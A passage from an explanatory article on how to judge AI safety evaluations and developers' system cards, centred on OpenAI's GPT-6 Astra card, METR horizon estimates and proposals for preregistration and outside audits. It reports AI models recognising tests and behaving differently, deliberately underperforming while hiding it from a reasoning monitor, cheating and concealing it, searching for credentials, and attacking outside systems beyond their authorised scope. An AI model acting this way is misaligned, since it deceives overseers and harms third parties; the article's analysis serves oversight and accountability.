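1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the results.

In a March note, METR (2026) examined how much such modelling choices matter, mainly for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had just corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow and so raised recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves gave horizons up to 35% lower still. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained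 the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the horizon fell because a handful of them have a large influence on the estimate.

The fitted curve can also change in odd ways. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

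The note works like a small multiverse analysis, and most of the alternative analyses lowered the estimate. The new estimates generally stayed within METR's published intervals, which often run from half the original estimate to double it. These intervals account for clustering because METR resamples families of similar tasks as well as individual tasks and attempts. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

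### Planning the evaluation in advance

A tester can preregister an evaluation much as a scientist preregisters an experiment. AISI wrote that it designed its tests, reviewed them and drafted the report before it started work on a new model. The plan covered the tasks, the scoring and the form of the conclusions. It set guidelines for elicitation but left out the final prompts and settings, because the tester has to experiment with the model to find out which ones work.

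The tester's choice of how much effort to put in matters most for false negatives. A plan could commit the tester to a minimum, such as a number of working days or attempts, and state which score would count as dangerous.

Vaccaro proposes a stricter preregistration template for experiments with AI agents. Researchers must give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the judge's instructions and the rule for handling refusals. They must also say how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Horton and colleagues have objected that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is then more necessary, because expense no longer discourages anyone from trying another version. The objection has some merit when anyone can rerun a published test, but outsiders can't do that when only the developer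 can use the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Some models can detect signs that a scenario is artificial and respond differently. Suppose a model would behave harmfully in 10% of real cases but recognises 80% of test scenarios and behaves well in those. Its measured rate of harmful behaviour will be about 2%. An evaluation with 50 trials will find no harmful behaviour 36% of the time. An evaluation with 1,000 trials will typically give a confidence interval of about 1% to 3%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate of 10%.

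Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. But the International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and says that measuring this is an open research problem. The bias could also go the other way, if a model behaves worse in a scenario it thinks is fake than it would in a real one. A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly.

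A clean result could mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Testing a finished model before its release can't settle which explanation is right. METR thinks that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

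## Judging a developer's own safety report

When a developer releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports how it tested the model for dangers and why it considers the release safe. Some developers call it a model card or model report. The developer chose the tests, ran them, decided what to include and interpreted the results. Readers can't rerun most of the tests, but they can check how well the results support the conclusion by asking six questions:

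1. What did the developer promise beforehand, and which results would have counted as dangerous?
2. Which tests did it run?
3. What did it leave out, including tests from earlier cards?
4. Which version of the model did it test, and with which safeguards?
5. How do the results lead to the conclusion?
6. Who outside the company tested the model or saw the data?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example to try them on because it is detailed and covers the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. OpenAI published it on 3 September and amended it several times that month.

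### What OpenAI promised and what it ran

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of danger. In biology, it rates a model High if the model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could do all the engineering without human help.

OpenAI ties these levels to test scores. One test for the High level has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Its threshold is 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. OpenAI also calculated the score with refusals counted as correct answers, so that safety training couldn't hide the model's knowledge, and got 63%. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI treats it as High.

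OpenAI used to run three tests of biological design for the Critical level. It is now retiring two and adding three, so its conclusion that Astra is below Critical rests on one old test and three new ones. OpenAI says the new tests are more informative and more relevant to real threats, and it reports results for the retired tests one last time. In a clinical trial this would be a declared change of outcome, which the CONSORT guideline allows. Readers should still compare Astra's scores on the retired tests with the old thresholds, because dropping a test that a model has just passed has the same effect as raising the threshold.

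After OpenAI finished training Astra, it wrote several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. This timing keeps Astra from learning the tests during training, which preregistration alone would not do. But it lets OpenAI design the tests when it may already know how the model tends to behave.

Other tests favour the new model because of how they were built. OpenAI built its set of difficult conversations around cases that existing models handled badly. It took its jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from attackers told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Suppose an old model and a new one each respond badly to 100 of the same 1,000 requests, with 50 failures in common. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails half the time, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that older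 models are expected to score lower on the jailbreak test.

A simulation provides better evidence of improvement. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final step. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

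### What it left out and which version it tested

OpenAI included some results it might have preferred to omit. For example, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords. But nobody outside OpenAI has a list of every test it ran, so readers can't tell whether it left out other results.

OpenAI disclosed some omissions and corrections. It dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to take over the model, because recent models pass nearly all of them. On 9 September it removed a chart "to reduce confusion". On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding it had set up the test incorrectly.

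Correcting a card is good practice, but readers then need to know which edition a claim comes from. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from launch day, states that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it behaves more as OpenAI intends. The same paragraph in the amended card adds that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what the results show.

The safeguards also varied from test to test. OpenAI ran its jailbreak and alignment tests without the extra protections ordinary users get, but left the protections for under-18s on when testing how Astra treats teenagers. Both choices are reasonable, but the jailbreak and alignment tests measure the model, while the teenager tests measure the product. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a "near-final" version.

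This check is getting harder because developers now sell one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two levels of safeguards, so a reader has to find out which form produced each result.

### How the results lead to the conclusion

OpenAI's reasoning for the High rating is easy to follow, but its conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology assumes that the model did its best. OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without being noticed. When told to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 85% to 69%. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to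 underperform and hide it, though it has seen such hiding mainly when it instructed the model to hide.

OpenAI is confident in releasing Astra, even though the model has become harder to monitor, because it did better than Sol on the alignment tests. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence about Astra's alignment. The alignment tests can't fully make up for weaker monitoring if Astra can often tell that it is being tested.

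### What outsiders found

The most useful check on OpenAI's results came from AISI. In OpenAI's own test, Astra and Sol worked on extremely hard hacking problems with a decoy system nearby that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked the decoy 55% of the time and Astra never did. AISI simulated similar problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by contributing malicious code to other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

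The two results are compatible because the temptations were different. AISI also warns that Astra often suspected its environment was simulated, and that it is unclear how much this affected its behaviour. Still, readers who saw only OpenAI's test would have had a better impression of Astra than readers who saw both.

Apollo had three days for testing, and AISI did not manage to test how well Astra can be monitored during long tasks. Both ran their own tests, which is different from checking OpenAI's data.

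### Audits of what developers disclose

Several groups have compared system cards across companies. The earliest comparison, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), looked in March 2025 at whether developers tested their models both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting around them, and testing with safeguards shows how well they work.

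| Model | Tested without safeguards | Tested with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, using a "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Yes |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba Qwen-2 | Not reported | Briefly |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

Meta's public account of its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers was one sentence saying that it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users.

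*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (July 2025), a summary by the same researchers, shows why both tests matter. On a test of knowledge alone, GPT-4o and o1 would have seemed about equally dangerous, since both correctly answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry. But when the researchers reworded the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

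In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) made a different complaint, that companies reported that their models did well on tests of dangerous capabilities and then concluded, without explaining why, that the models were safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI rated it just short of dangerous and did not say what score would have changed that rating. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

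He also gives examples of weak elicitation, which he admits he cherry-picked. Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its models on a set of AI research tasks. METR had got 0.51 from the same model, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. On another test of AI research, Google DeepMind's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

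In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared the disclosures of eight developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests in all four areas covered: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and deception or other misaligned behaviour. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba described no tests in any of these areas. The institute credited only Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai with running their final tests on the version they released. The comparison was based on what companies disclosed, so a company with poor tests could still do well.

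The developers have since replaced all of these models, and some have improved their reports. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described tests on a "helpful-only" version, which is trained not to refuse. For Astra's biology tests, OpenAI gives the thresholds and explains how the results led to the rating, which is much of what Stein-Perlman had asked for.

The improvement at the leading companies may not extend to the whole field. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. In January 2026, 75% of the models had cards with some safety information. Often this was only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of any test. More popular models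 did not have better documentation.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 102,000 published test results, not just on safety. For 98% of model-test combinations, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

### When a model reaches the threshold

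Developers often retire a test because every new model does well on it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. That is a good reason to drop a test from a leaderboard. But if a safety test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a high score means the test can no longer rule that ability out. The developer then needs better evidence or stronger safeguards.

Anthropic said about Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one set of questions on laboratory skills was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic used the same questions in its report on the Claude 4 models, stated that the models were below the threshold, and did not mention its earlier warning. Anthropic had also planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but later allowed only one attempt. For a model that succeeds in 10% of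 its attempts, this change cuts the chance of passing from 65% to 10%.

Two of OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology may also be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. Since OpenAI already treats Astra as High, retiring them would not weaken its safeguards. Replacing the tests for Critical matters more, because their results determine whether stricter safeguards apply.

A developer can also rewrite the threshold. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, a model used to reach the threshold if it could significantly help people trying to create new biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the test to whether the model could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". The new wording treats a shortage of leading specialists as the main obstacle to such weapons. Anthropic called the change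 a clarification in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 and a revision in the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), calls it a weakening, because a model could help a great deal in other ways without replacing a top specialist. He is right that the new threshold is harder to reach. It could still describe the real danger better, but Anthropic needs evidence for that, especially since its models were approaching the old threshold when it made the change.

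As models outgrow numerical tests, the judgement of a developer's staff becomes more important. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's evidence on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could automate AI research included automated tasks and an internal survey about the model. Anthropic kept the next major model, Claude Opus 4.5, at its existing safety level, and Mowshowitz called that decision "non-trivial" in *Claude Opus 4.5*. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model at the same level but thought the process for making these decisions was breaking down.

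Staff who use a model every day may notice abilities that a test misses, so replacing scores with their judgement can make an assessment more accurate. It also makes the assessment harder to check, because readers can't recalculate an opinion. Checking matters because the staff work for a company that wants to release the model.

Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This argument is sensible if the earlier judgement was right and the safeguards are equally strong, but small increases in risk can add up. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If each new model were allowed 10% more risk than the last,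 the fifth new model would have 61% more than the original.

Readers should also check the original wording of a developer's promises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first said that an earlier commitment covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic later changed this to "all future frontier models" to match what it had originally written. The correction made the card more accurate, but it also showed that the commitment was narrower than the card had first suggested.

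### Is this like p-hacking?

Developers have the opportunity and the motive to select results. They make most of their choices in private and can easily rerun a test, and a bad result can delay a product. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite cases from other industries in which companies misled the public about safety, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's concealment of data on the painkiller Vioxx.

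There is also no registry of the safety tests developers run, so nobody can calculate what share of the worrying results developers publish. Turner and colleagues could show that medical journals exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants only because the FDA had a record of every trial.

The comparison with p-hacking is weaker on statistics because developers seldom claim in a system card that a result is significant. They usually claim that a score is below a threshold, so there is no 5% false positive rate to inflate. When they do discuss significance, they may prefer a result that is not significant. Astra did worse than Sol at responding safely to hateful requests that included images, and OpenAI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. With a small enough test, even a real decline would usually not be significant.

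Most of Stein-Perlman's complaints would remain even if developers published every test they ran. Weak elicitation can miss a danger even when a developer reports every result, and a developer can publish complete data without explaining its conclusion.

Developers also publish results that count against them. Nearly a month before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. It later confirmed the rating and, according to its *Path to Astra*, planned to limit the most advanced hacking capabilities to a group of testers at first. This shows that OpenAI does not hide every alarming result and that such a result can change how it releases a model, but not how many other results it left out. A Critical rating also helps sell the model to customers who want to find security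 flaws. OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor has no such commercial benefit, so it is better evidence of candour.

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, the tests worked as intended and a bad result stopped a release. But system cards normally accompany releases, so the models that do worst in testing may never get one. Someone who read only system cards would then underestimate how often tests find serious problems, just as someone who read only medical journals would overestimate how well antidepressants work.

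The known problems with developers' safety reports are closer to selective reporting than to p-hacking. Public evidence shows that developers have changed tests and thresholds and left out important details, but not that they routinely run many versions of a safety test and publish the most reassuring result. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies doing this with tests of general ability, but mention it for safety tests only as a future possibility.

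### Better reports, registered plans and outside audits

The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much control they leave to the developer.

| Remedy | What it gives readers | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A checklist of what to report about each test | Which tests to run |
| Audit cards | Details of who did the testing, and with what access and funding | Whether to let outsiders in |
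| Evaluation Cards | Published results in one place, with gaps marked | Which results to publish |
| Preregistration | A dated plan to compare with the report | How demanding the plan is |
| Outside audits | An independent check of private evidence | Much of the access, unless a law requires it |

STREAM, published in August 2025, lists what developers should report about question-based tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The list includes the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a human comparison. It also includes which results would have disproved the developer's conclusion, whether the developer registered them in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. STREAM rates only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can satisfy every item with a weak test.

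Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in *Audit Cards* (April 2025) that evaluation reports include more information about the testers. They scored 20 reports from 0 to 2 on several kinds of information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. The last two matter because testers with little time or a financial stake are less likely to find a problem.

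Developers have to fill in a checklist themselves. Evaluation Cards, introduced in June 2026, instead use software to gather public results and mark what is missing. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The software can't find unpublished tests, and the project leaves preregistration to other systems.

Preregistration would directly address unreported tests and moving thresholds. AISI already plans its evaluations in advance, and a developer could register a similar plan, including its danger thresholds, before testing the final model. The developer could still add tests later if it labelled them as additions.

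Publishing a detailed plan might reveal dangerous information or let the developer's own staff train the model on the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the sensitive details of a report to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The same body could keep the plan sealed. Someone would also have to compare the plan with the finished report. Medical journals often fail to check studies against their registered plans, even when the registry is public.

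In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information is not enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of it secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret it. They propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. The first corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

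An auditor the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. They also want auditors to be able to set their own tests instead of only checking the developer's.

The laws these researchers discuss mainly require disclosure. Chae and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but the governor vetoed it. According to Bowen and colleagues, the bill did not explicitly require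 tests both with and without safeguards, whereas the second draft of the EU's code of practice did. Requiring a particular comparison constrains developers more than a general duty to disclose risks, because they can't comply by reporting only the more favorable result.
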